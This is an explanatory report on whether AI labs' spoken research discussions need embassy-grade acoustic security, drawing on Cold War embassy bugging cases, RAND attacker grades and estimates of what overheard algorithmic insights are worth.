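# Do spoken research discussions at AI labs need embassy-grade acoustic protection?

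## What embassy-grade protection is and why embassies have it

Embassy-grade protection is the set of measures governments use to keep conversations private in buildings on territory that a hostile intelligence service may control. It includes sound insulation, metal shielding against radio signals, strict control over builders and materials, and regular searches for hidden microphones. Governments developed it for diplomats. A newer question, which arises because a lab holds two different kinds of secret, is whether laboratories that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need it for research meetings.

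A lab's secrets include its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and its algorithmic insights, the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Weights are very large files, and a lab can keep them on a small number of guarded servers. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a lab cannot gather them in one guarded place. Experts at their workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

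A thief who copies a model's weights has a working model the same day, but a stolen insight is useful only once someone with chips, data and engineers applies it. It can then improve every model they go on to train. The most dangerous eavesdropper is therefore one backed by a serious AI programme or able to sell to one, which suggests that states are the main concern.

Listening in on a room is a form of close access, meaning spying that needs someone or something physically near the target. How far an attacker can get depends partly on resources. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND researchers Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues grade attackers by operational capacity (OC), and each grade has a matching level of defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights.

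| Grade | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | A lone professional looking for an opening | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate, or an insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| OC4 | A leading state service on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | A leading state service on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

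Anyone on this scale can leave a recording phone in a meeting room. Getting a device into a guarded building and keeping it working there for months is mostly limited to the last two grades. The table covers only people, time and money, but for embassies, whose country the building is in has mattered at least as much, as two cases from Moscow show.

### The carving in the ambassador's study

In August 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It contained a microphone with no battery or wires. As CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* explains, Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at the carving from a car outside. Speech in the room moved a thin diaphragm in the device, which altered the radio signal, and a receiver outside recovered the voices. When the operators switched the beam off, a searcher had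 almost nothing to find.

The carving hung in Spaso House, the ambassador's residence, though people often place it in the embassy itself. How long it worked there is uncertain. *Cold War* (2021), a museum page from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives six years of eavesdropping. NSA's *“The Thing” and I*, a fuller and more careful history, gives the best estimate from State Department security staff, which is that the device was installed shortly before a new ambassador arrived in 1949. That would make it nearer three years.

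The Americans had hints of a bug before they found it. In 1951 an army signals officer, acting on a tip, used a radio receiver to pick up a conversation from the ambassador's office in the chancery, the embassy's main office building. Technicians took that room apart and found nothing. The same year someone ran a metal detector over the carving and also found nothing. In September 1952 Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, moved into the residence as a supposed house guest, had a colleague sneak his equipment in, and arranged for Ambassador George Kennan to dictate a fake secret memorandum. Within moments Bezjian heard Kennan's voice on his own receiver and could follow the signal to the wall. He needed the eavesdroppers to be listening because a bug sweep, the technical search of a room for hidden devices, could detect little while the beam was off.

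The cavity inside the carving was larger than the device required, so the State Department's investigators suspected that someone had replaced an earlier, bigger version. Getting into the house to do this would not have been difficult. The Republican congressman Henry Hyde (1990), in *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'*, cites Kennan's recollection that Soviet supervisors had overseen the redecoration of the house with no American present. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012), the Soviet caretaker also kept his basement flat there locked, and no American official seems to have asked for a key until 1952.

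### The chancery that came with its microphones

By the 1960s the U.S. embassy in Moscow had outgrown its offices, and the Soviet Union wanted new ones in Washington. The two governments agreed to exchange sites in 1969 and settled the building terms in 1972. According to the embassy's *About the Embassy*, the host country would supply the materials and build the foundations and structure, while the owner would choose the other materials and finish the top four floors itself.

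Soviet factories cast the concrete parts for the American chancery in Moscow without American supervision, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). On site, 20 to 30 US Navy construction troops watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers. The American blueprints labelled almost every office by name, so the KGB, the Soviet security service, could tell where sensitive conversations would take place. For their own embassy in Washington, the Soviets accepted only concrete poured on site, inspected materials before use, and had about 30 of their own people supervise 100 Americans.

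Workers laid the cornerstone of the new US embassy in Moscow in September 1979. In 1980 a KGB defector, Victor Sheymov, warned that the KGB planned to embed devices in the precast concrete and steel beams. Construction continued for five more years, in part because American intelligence agencies believed they could find and disable whatever the KGB put in. The State Department stopped work in August 1985. Inspectors later found lengths of reinforcing steel that had been turned into transmitters, and a power source inside a wall. They also found loose diodes, wrenches and pipes in the concrete, which the builders had apparently added to confuse detection equipment.

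No witness before the Senate committee was confident that the building could be made safe, and the committee recommended demolishing it even though the government had already spent $23 million of a $65 million budget. President Reagan came to the same view in 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Decides to Raze Bugged Moscow Offices* reported. Cost was the obstacle, so in 1991 the State Department offered Congress a cheaper plan, which officials called the "top hat," to remove the top of the building and put new secure floors in its place. A full replacement would have cost up to $300 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

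The United States chose an expanded version of the top hat plan. After Russia agreed in 1992 to let Americans do the work, a contractor with top-secret clearance cut the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four floors and a penthouse. Armed guards escorted the materials from Finland. Sensitive work moved to the new floors, and the old floors below were used for public business. The chancery opened in May 2000 at a total cost of more than $370 million. Security accounts for only part of that total, since GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987), an audit for Congress, attributed earlier overruns in the wider complex partly to poor Soviet materials and a contractor who fell behind schedule.

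In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, handed the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for the bugging of the embassy building, along with some of the instruments. Strauss answered that people would assume Bakatin had kept a quarter of them back. Bakatin may well have been sincere, but the Americans could not check that the plans were complete, so they did not make the building usable.

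### What the host could do, and what a foreign service can do abroad

The KGB in these cases was a very capable attacker, surely OC5 on the RAND scale, and it was operating in its own country. The embassy stood on Soviet land, and Sheymov described plans to tunnel to the new building's foundations. Soviet firms made that building's walls. More than 200 Soviet citizens held support jobs inside the old embassy in 1985. The Soviet state owned the power and telephone lines and the surrounding buildings, including a place of worship whose lights came on at odd hours and which American engineers suspected was used to support the bugs. Soviet police would not question the men in the car outside the residence. If one attempt failed, the KGB could try again the next year, because the embassy and its caretaker would still be there.

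How much of this carries over to an AI lab in San Francisco or London, with a foreign state as the presumed adversary?

The risks an embassy faces from its builders and land mostly do not apply to a lab. A lab chooses its landlord and contractor, so a foreign service that wanted microphones in the concrete would have to infiltrate a local firm, at some risk, for a single chance during construction. It could bribe or place one electrician, but it could not supply the whole crew and the factory. The foreign state also doesn't control the utilities and telephone networks, though it may try to break into them.

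A lab is more exposed to its neighbours than it may think. Anyone can rent the office upstairs or a flat across the street through a front company, and large cities also contain diplomatic premises that the local police may not enter. Hyde complained that the United States had let the Soviets put a consulate in San Francisco on a site ideal for intercepting communications. Washington ordered the Russian consulate there to close in 2017. American rules for secure rooms address the same risk by allowing for additional precautions in areas where high-threat countries have a diplomatic presence.

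Labs, like embassies, also face a risk from people who have access to the building. A lab employs cleaners, caterers and contractors, recruits researchers from all over the world, and receives visitors and gifts. The carving is the only one of the two Moscow cases that a foreign service could plausibly repeat in California, since a gift doesn't require control of the building site and a van can park on most streets. Maintaining the device would be harder without a cooperative caretaker.

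Unlike an embassy, a lab has the local police on its side. A foreign officer who plants a bug in San Francisco or London is committing a crime in a country whose security services are looking for him, and he risks being caught each time he returns to change a battery. Waiting also helps him less clearly than it helps someone bugging an embassy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks while others do so for years, and a lab can change rooms whenever it likes.

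Bugging is still possible on home ground. In 1999 American investigators found a Russian transmitter inside a piece of wooden moulding in a conference room at the State Department's headquarters in Washington. Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug* reported that its batteries might have kept it broadcasting for as long as four years, and that Czech agents had attempted something similar in the same department in 1966. So a determined service can get a device into a government office in a friendly capital, and an AI lab is probably easier to enter. But the Russians had hidden only one battery-powered device in Washington, while the KGB had bugged a whole building in Moscow. Once the FBI knew of the device, its agents also staged conversations in the room to feed the listeners false information. A host country's police can do that, but the Americans in Moscow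 had managed it for only one evening, when Kennan staged his dictation.

If a lab opened an office in a country whose government it feared, it would be in the same position as an embassy, and the Moscow cases would apply almost unchanged.

### Three kinds of room

The argument about labs tends to run together rooms that differ a great deal in cost and purpose, so it helps to fix three.

Nearly every company has ordinary closed meeting rooms, with a door that shuts, light office walls, perhaps a glass front, and phones and laptops on the table. Their designers wanted people next door to be able to work and did not consider a listener trying to make out the words.

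A domestic secure room follows the US government's standard for protecting its most closely held secrets. The government calls a room or building accredited for such material a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF. Intelligence Community Directive 705, or ICD 705, governs these facilities, and its detailed specifications cover walls, doors, sound, alarms, and the phones people may bring in. The stated aims are to keep information from leaking through stray electronic signals or being accidentally overheard or seen, and to detect break-ins. A private lab could build to the same specifications without holding government secrets. In this report, "domestic secure room" means a room built to the ICD 705 standard as it applies inside the United States, wherever the lab is.

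Embassy-grade rooms are designed on the assumption that an opponent may own the building next door and employ the people building the room. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2012) has one chapter on rooms inside the United States and two on rooms abroad, one of them for posts under an ambassador's authority. Only the chapters on rooms abroad have sections on buying construction materials, moving them securely and guarding them in storage. Extra layers of security around the room are required abroad, while in the United States they are one of the factors an official may consider. American officials need a formal waiver to exceed the standard, even where the risk seems to justify it.

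Even embassies limit this kind of protection. On his first trip to Moscow, in 1973, the future Secretary of State George Shultz learned that the only place in the city to talk privately was a claustrophobic box in the middle of the old embassy, surrounded by electronic defences.

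## How much of a research secret can be spoken aloud

An eavesdropper can often use a diplomatic secret, such as the lowest price a government will accept in a negotiation, right away. A research secret usually takes more work to use, because somebody still has to build what the speakers described. So the case for protecting a lab's rooms depends on how much of an algorithmic insight a listener can learn from speech, and on whether the listener could use it before everyone else caught up.

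### Nine kilobytes against a terabyte

Speech conveys information slowly. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found a rate of about 39 bits a second that varied little between languages. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), an account of the study by the French research agency CNRS, explains the method. Ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. They counted a syllable as carrying more information if it was harder to guess from the one before it. Spanish speakers say more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each syllable carries less information.

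At that rate, a thirty-minute talk carries 70,200 bits, or about 9 kilobytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, more than 100 million times as much. Passing on the weights by voice would take about 6,500 years.

An eavesdropper has to move a recording, which is larger than the information in it. Half an hour of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits a second, takes up 3.6 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo. That is nearly 300,000 times smaller than the weights. A lab can watch for a terabyte leaving its servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that insights lack this "size defense".

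Bits measure how hard a message is to guess, which has little to do with what it is worth. Half an hour of talk about last night's football also carries nine kilobytes. The rate is only a rough guide, since the speakers were reading out descriptions of everyday situations, whereas a research meeting has pauses, jargon and people pointing at a whiteboard. The calculation also ignores what the listener already knows. "Grow the data as fast as the model" takes about three seconds to say and would mean nothing to a passer-by, but it could have saved a lot of money for a team about to train a large language model in 2021.

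That sentence sums up a real result. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend extra computation mainly on making models larger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a model's size and its training data should grow equally, a rule called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, at the computing scale of 2023, the change reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7. A developer following the older advice would then have needed $370 million of computation to match what $100 million bought under the newer rule. The estimate is an extrapolation, and it assumes that developers had followed the older advice, which is unclear for many models.

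Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, may have had something like this in mind in March 2025, when he said of the AI industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. He gave no example, and he was asking for more government help against industrial espionage, so the remark is evidence only of what he believes or wants the government to believe. But the Chinchilla figures suggest that the order of magnitude is plausible.

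### What a listener would leave with

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties to judge how hard an insight is to protect. Complexity and size determine how much there is to say or copy. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where it is kept, whether in code, documents, slides or someone's head. Observability is how much an outsider could work out from the finished product. They add two properties that affect the insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models and hardware, and shelf life is how long it gives an advantage. They see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

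Three examples come out very differently on these properties. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| | A compact idea, such as attention | A training recipe | A pipeline of tens of thousands of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | A few sentences | Dozens of settings, with reasons | Far too much to say |
| Access | Everyone building the model | The training team and its managers | Many engineers, each working on a part |
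| Medium | Heads, whiteboards, code | Files, documents, conversation | Almost entirely code |
| Observability | Low until someone publishes or hints | Low | Low, though price and speed give clues |
| Transferability | Very high | Moderate, since settings depend on data and scale | Low outside the lab's own systems |
| Shelf life | Until publication or rediscovery | Perhaps a model generation | Years, though parts of it date |
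| What the listener leaves with | Nearly all of it | The main choices and the failures | Names, purposes and faults |

The transformer is built around a mechanism called attention. For each word in a passage, the network scores how relevant every other word is, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the words' internal representations in those proportions. It does this for all the words at once, whereas older designs called LSTMs worked through a passage in order, so it makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. A researcher could explain this in a minute, and someone listening at Google early in 2017 would have learned the core of the idea months before "Attention Is All You Need" appeared that June.

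A listener might not have recognized the transformer's importance. Gundlach and colleagues compared small transformers with LSTMs and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They put the gap at about 77 times at 2017 computing levels and extrapolated it to 352 times at 2023 levels. Google published the idea for anyone to use, which suggests that the people discussing it did not know what it would be worth either.

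A training recipe is the set of choices behind a particular model, including which data to use and in what mixture, how quickly to adjust the weights, when to stop, and what to do when a run becomes unstable. Someone listening to a meeting would learn the direction of these choices and often the reasons for them. They would learn the exact values less reliably, because people in the room can see them on a screen and may refer to "the settings from Tuesday". Weeks of listening would fill in many of the gaps. The recipe is also in the lab's code, documents and messages, and a thief who got into those would have the exact values.

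A large pipeline has too much code to leak through conversation. Reading 50,000 lines aloud at five seconds a line would take almost 70 hours. Code on this scale leaks as files. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, reports that Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. Reading those lines aloud at the same speed would take 29 days without a break. An eavesdropper in the pipeline team's meeting room would learn what the parts are called, which of them break and who looks after them, which would mostly be useful for planning a break-in to the network.

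Protecting rooms therefore matters most for compact ideas and for the talk that surrounds recipes.

### What such knowledge is worth

One way to value an insight is by the computation it saves. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is about a 2.8-fold gain each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei said in 2025 that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year.

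More recent work complicates these figures. Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and added published estimates for those they could not test. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the whole period. Gundlach and colleagues trace 88% of the gain they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, both of which bring larger gains at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, is more sceptical. It estimates that, leaving out the transformer, training efficiency has probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

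If this is right, a few ideas matter enormously and most adjustments matter little. A bug in a meeting room would pick up months of talk about small improvements and, with luck, one conversation that justified the whole operation. The chance of that is small, but a state can keep listening for years.

A thief also would not need to steal much of this progress, because the yearly rates include methods that developers published or that several of them worked out independently. The part worth stealing is what one lab knows and the others do not. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure that part in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a single test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of computation from the effects of release date and developer. Differences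 between developers explained 14 to 18% of the differences in performance. Among ten major developers, computing efficiency ranged from 2.3 times that of small developers for DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, to about 60 times for Microsoft.

The advantage shows up mostly in small, cheap models. For the best-performing models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to the amount of computation. This is probably the best evidence against worrying about overheard insights, but it has gaps. They estimated computation from a model's size and the amount of training data, which works poorly for newer methods that train models to reason by trial and error. Their data stop just as those methods were spreading. The company effect also includes good data and good engineering, which a microphone would not pick up.

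Efficiency figures leave out the value of knowing what does not work. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, reports in a newsletter, *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), that most of the computation AI labs pay for goes into experiments. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and tests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments, but they discuss them all the time to keep colleagues from repeating them, so a microphone is quite a good way to collect that knowledge.

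It is hard to say how much work an overheard conversation would save a thief. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from competitors does not spare them from experimenting. Methods also interfere with each other. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested one at a time, the total gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. A thief who overheard a list of good ideas would still have to find out which ones work together.

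Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more valuable, in certain respects, than any single set of weights, because a method can outlast any one model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers and made chatbots much more useful.

### What words leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that none of them succeeded from written sources alone, and that those who did succeed had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from a go-between who had never made the laser work was not enough, and even help from a successful builder often failed unless the contact lasted some time. Collins called what they were missing tacit knowledge,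 meaning skill that people cannot fully put into words.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found the same thing in nuclear weapons design, where the stakes are much higher. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who described judgement that newcomers acquire by working alongside experienced colleagues for years. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped passing it on, later generations would have to reinvent part of it. Soviet experience partly fits this. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Historians usually credit the espionage with saving them a year or two.

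Machine learning relies on a lot of tacit knowledge. Many methods are simple to state but hard to get working, and a team that has trained several large models can recognise trouble in a graph that less experienced people could not interpret. A recording would not pass on that skill, so an intelligence officer with a transcript would be in much the same position as the go-between in Collins's study.

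Collins's laboratories failed when they worked from published papers, which leave out the trial and error. But a hidden microphone would record colleagues telling each other, week after week, what went wrong and what they changed. The listener cannot ask questions or watch anyone's hands, but there is less to watch in AI research, because much of the skill ends up as settings and code that work the same way for whoever types them in. A state with a capable lab can also give the transcript to people who have trained large models and lack only the missing idea. The need for tacit knowledge therefore protects a lab well against a criminal gang or a country starting from nothing, but poorly against the few rivals it has most reason to fear.

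### Whether the thief could afford to use it

Even a thief with the right skills may have far less computing power than the lab that had the idea. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and it doubts that copying other labs' ideas could make up for a gap of that size. If a method's benefit grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, a thief with a tenth of the computation gains less from it than the lab that invented it.

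This objection is persuasive as a forecast of who will lead the field, but it is a weaker reason not to guard a room, since a theft can do harm even if the thief never takes the lead. Some insights also take few resources to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out methods that developers apply after the main training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a small, targeted set of examples) and better ways of prompting a model or connecting it to tools. A small team could use these methods to improve a model that is already free to download.

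### How long the secret lasts

Research secrets in this field don't last long. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek published the paper on its reasoning model R1 on 22 January 2025, a little over four months later. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek had eavesdropped on anyone. Epoch AI notes that several labs followed o1 within months, some of them using several times less computation. In March 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had also developed reasoning models. Earlier, after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it in seven months with limited public information.

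Some researchers conclude that there is little to steal. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that AI companies don't have much secret sauce, because open-weight models (those anyone can download) are not far behind despite less computation and worse data. It ranks algorithms and architecture as historically the least important kind of insider knowledge. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that test scores overstate the open models' abilities, because their developers concentrate on the skills the tests cover and are less careful to keep test questions out of the training data. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology quoted in Fast Company Middle East, thinks the gap between the best closed models and open ones is shrinking quickly.

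The narrowing gap is ambiguous evidence. Followers may be catching up because secrets matter little, or because secrets leak. Epoch AI lists researchers' gossip and moves between labs among the ways ideas spread. Competitors can also learn from a product without knowing how it was built. According to the OECD's summary, Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using networks of accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude model. A lab could therefore lose ground through its product even if nobody could overhear its meetings.

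Even a short lead can be worth a lot of money. If methods become about three times as efficient each year, a four-month lead would cut the computation for a training run by about a third. On a billion-dollar run, that would save over $300 million. An overheard conversation would supply only a fraction of such a lead, but even a tenth would be worth $30 million, three times the budget RAND assumes for a standard operation by a leading state service (OC4). These are generous assumptions, since most labs' runs cost far less and most conversations contain nothing this valuable.

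The gap between o1 and R1 also understates what a listener could gain, because it starts on the day OpenAI showed publicly that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners believed they could break once one had done it. Before the release, the most valuable thing anyone could overhear at OpenAI may have been that training models to reason at length was working. Someone could say that in seconds, and a rival who heard it would know where to focus the next six months of experiments.

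Acting on a stolen insight takes time. Epoch AI supposes that a lab which understood a competitor's method on the day of release would still need about three months for a new training run, not counting the time spent finding out what makes the method succeed. Cheaper methods, applied after the main training, take less time. For a large run, an insight that the rest of the field will rediscover in four months is worth stealing only if the thief hears it almost at once. A recorder collected at the end of the quarter would deliver it too late.

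## How conversation is collected from a room

Before an analyst can use a remark made in a meeting room, eavesdroppers must choose the room, get a microphone into or near it, keep the microphone working, get the sound out, and find the useful minutes in many hours of talk. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from operations that failed or participants who later talked, so eavesdroppers are probably more competent than they appear in the public record.

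### Choosing the room and where to listen from

The KGB could see from the Moscow embassy's blueprints which offices mattered. In a company, employees and anyone else who can see the meeting calendar know which rooms matter. Choosing the wrong room causes no technical fault, so a working device could record six months of job interviews.

Labs unintentionally make it harder to choose which room to bug, because researchers talk at their desks, over lunch and on video calls as well as in meeting rooms. If a lab spread its important discussions evenly over fifty rooms, a microphone in one of them would pick up 2%. But teams have habits, and an eavesdropper who knows that a team always meets in the same room could hear a much larger share of its discussions. A boardroom is an easier choice, though executives are less likely to discuss how a method works than whether it works and how much to spend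 on it. The case of o1 suggests that this can be worth overhearing too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat listening from inside a building, from outside it, and through equipment already there as separate kinds of attack.

A microphone inside the room gives the clearest sound, and the attacker needs to be in the building only long enough to place or activate it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that such devices often extend what a recruited insider can do. For example, an employee can leave a recorder in a room to capture meetings he isn't invited to.

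Listening from outside avoids a break-in, but distance, traffic and walls all degrade the sound. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a handheld directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres, though that is the manufacturer's figure and presumably applies to good conditions. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects vibrating in response to sound, so a view through a window may be enough. The simplest method is to listen from the next room, which needs no special equipment because ordinary office partitions let a good deal of speech through.

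The third possibility is that an attacker listens through the lab's own equipment, such as conferencing systems, speakerphones and smart displays. In 2018 security researchers disclosed flaws in Crestron touch panels, which were then common in hotels and conference rooms, and warned that an attacker could use them for covert monitoring. In 2021 attackers got into the camera feeds of some customers of Verkada, a security-camera company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite both cases, though neither involved anyone stealing research. An attacker who has broken into a phone also has a microphone, a battery and an internet connection in any meeting its owner brings it to.

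### Getting in

In 2004 Australia was negotiating with Timor-Leste over oil and gas worth billions of dollars. The Canberra lawyer Bernard Collaery said in a radio interview that the head of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service had sent technicians to put listening devices in the walls of Timor-Leste's cabinet offices in Dili (transcript in Asia Pacific Solidarity Network, 2014). An Australian aid programme was renovating the offices at the time, and Collaery said the technicians used it to get in.

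The operation became public because one of the team, an officer known as Witness K, objected to it. He complained to Australia's intelligence watchdog after Alexander Downer, who was foreign minister during the operation, took a well-paid consultancy with Woodside Petroleum, the company developing the gas. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Story of the Shameful Timor Prosecution* explains that the watchdog agreed he could disclose his evidence in any related legal proceedings. In April 2013 Timor-Leste asked for arbitration, arguing that the spying invalidated a treaty between the two countries, according to a chronology by La'o Hamutuk, a Timorese research group. That December Australian security officers raided Collaery's office and K's home. Michael West Media reports that they took earlier versions of an affidavit in which K described the bugging.

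Australian governments have neither confirmed nor denied the operation. But the Law Council of Australia's *Witness K/Collaery prosecution* (2018) records that the government charged both men in 2018 with communicating intelligence information about it, which it could hardly have done if K had made the story up. K pleaded guilty in 2021 and received a suspended sentence, and the government dropped its case against Collaery in 2022. So the bugging is about as well established as a secret operation can be. The use of the aid programme as cover is less certain, because it rests largely on Collaery's account and press reports.

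Foreign governments helped build the walls in both Timor-Leste and the Moscow chancery. The closest equivalent at a lab is an office refit, when unfamiliar workers come and go for weeks and an open wall seems normal.

Attackers can also get in under the cover of routine work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a case at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, where intruders posed as janitors to install devices that record typing. They also cite a 2016 study in which authorized testers tried to collect sensitive information by looking around the offices of 46 companies in eight countries. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. 3M, which sells privacy screens, paid for the study, which is a reason for some doubt about the exact figure. Even so, staff in many offices evidently let strangers walk around. Someone who can read a screen unchallenged could probably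 also leave a listening device.

### Keeping it running and getting the sound out

A hidden device needs power and eventually repair. Watergate is the best-known failure at this stage. Burglars bugged the Democratic National Committee's offices and returned three weeks later, in June 1972, partly because one of the devices was not working properly. A security guard noticed tape on a door lock, and police arrested them. Each return visit carries roughly the same risk as the original entry, so the chance of being caught grows with the number of visits. If each visit has a 5% chance of going wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten visits will.

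The sound can leave the room as a radio signal, through a network, or on a recorder that someone collects. Transmission is fast, which matters if an insight is valuable for only a few months, but a searcher may detect the signal, and a receiver may have to be nearby. The FBI found the Russian bug in the State Department because its agents noticed a Russian diplomat, Stanislav Gusev, repeatedly loitering outside the building in 1999.

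A recorder sends no signal while it runs, but somebody has to come back for it. That is much harder for an outsider than for an employee who is in the building every day.

A foreign intelligence service that built a building's network may be able to send recordings out through it. Some people think this happened at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, a $200 million building that China paid for and built, along with its computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the building's servers had been sending data to Shanghai every night. According to Quartz's *China "gifted" the African Union a headquarters building*, technicians noticed in January 2017 that data use peaked between midnight and 2 a.m., when the building was empty. DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* reports that, according to *Le Monde*, Ethiopian experts then swept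 the building and removed microphones from desks and walls.

China denied all of it. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who chaired the African Union's commission, said he had seen "no evidence of espionage in the building", as Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported. New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* points out that *Le Monde* relied on several unnamed people inside the African Union. Those people may well have been right, and the African Union had reasons to play the story down because its headquarters was a gift. But the evidence is much weaker than for Timor-Leste, and it is weakest for the microphones, because finding one does not show who put it there or whether anyone listened to it.

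The nightly peak in traffic also points to something other than speech. Copying documents and databases can produce a peak like that, but conversation from a few rooms is too little data to cause one.

### Finding the useful minutes

An eight-hour day of speech, compressed to 16 kilobits a second, takes up about 58 megabytes. A working year of 250 such days takes up 14.4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so the recordings are easy to store and transmit. For most of the history of eavesdropping, the main limit was the number of people available to listen.

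In 1955 and 1956, the CIA and British intelligence tapped Soviet military cables in Berlin from a tunnel and recorded about 40,000 hours of telephone calls. Soviet troops uncovered the tunnel in April 1956. According to the CIA's history of the operation, its transcribers did not finish until September 1958.

Twenty meeting rooms, each in use for a working year of 2,000 hours, would produce 40,000 hours of audio. A typist needs roughly four hours to transcribe each hour of clear speech, so one room would keep four people busy full time. Twenty-five rooms would occupy all 100 people in an OC4 operation, leaving nobody for other work such as placing the bugs. Most of the typists would also be unable to tell which remarks about training were important.

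Large intelligence services began to overcome this limit years ago. In *The Computers Are Listening* (2015), Dan Froomkin of The Intercept used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to show that the NSA could turn phone calls into rough, searchable transcripts. NSA staff had been calling the technology "Google for Voice" for nearly a decade. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that anyone can download and run, and in 2023 it began selling transcription with Whisper for $0.006 a minute. At that price, transcribing a year of conversation from one room costs $720, and transcribing the Berlin tunnel's calls would have cost $14,400. A spy service would not send its recordings to OpenAI, but the price suggests how little computation transcription takes.

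Searching the transcripts for keywords works badly if the listener doesn't know the code names teams give their projects. A language model can instead read everything and pick out the passages in which people discuss a result or explain why something failed. If people talked in a room for 2,000 hours a year at 150 words a minute, they would produce 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens (the pieces of text that language models process). Even at $10 per million tokens, reading it all once would cost $240. If the model flagged 1% of the recordings, an expert in machine learning would have 20 hours of audio to check instead of 2,000.

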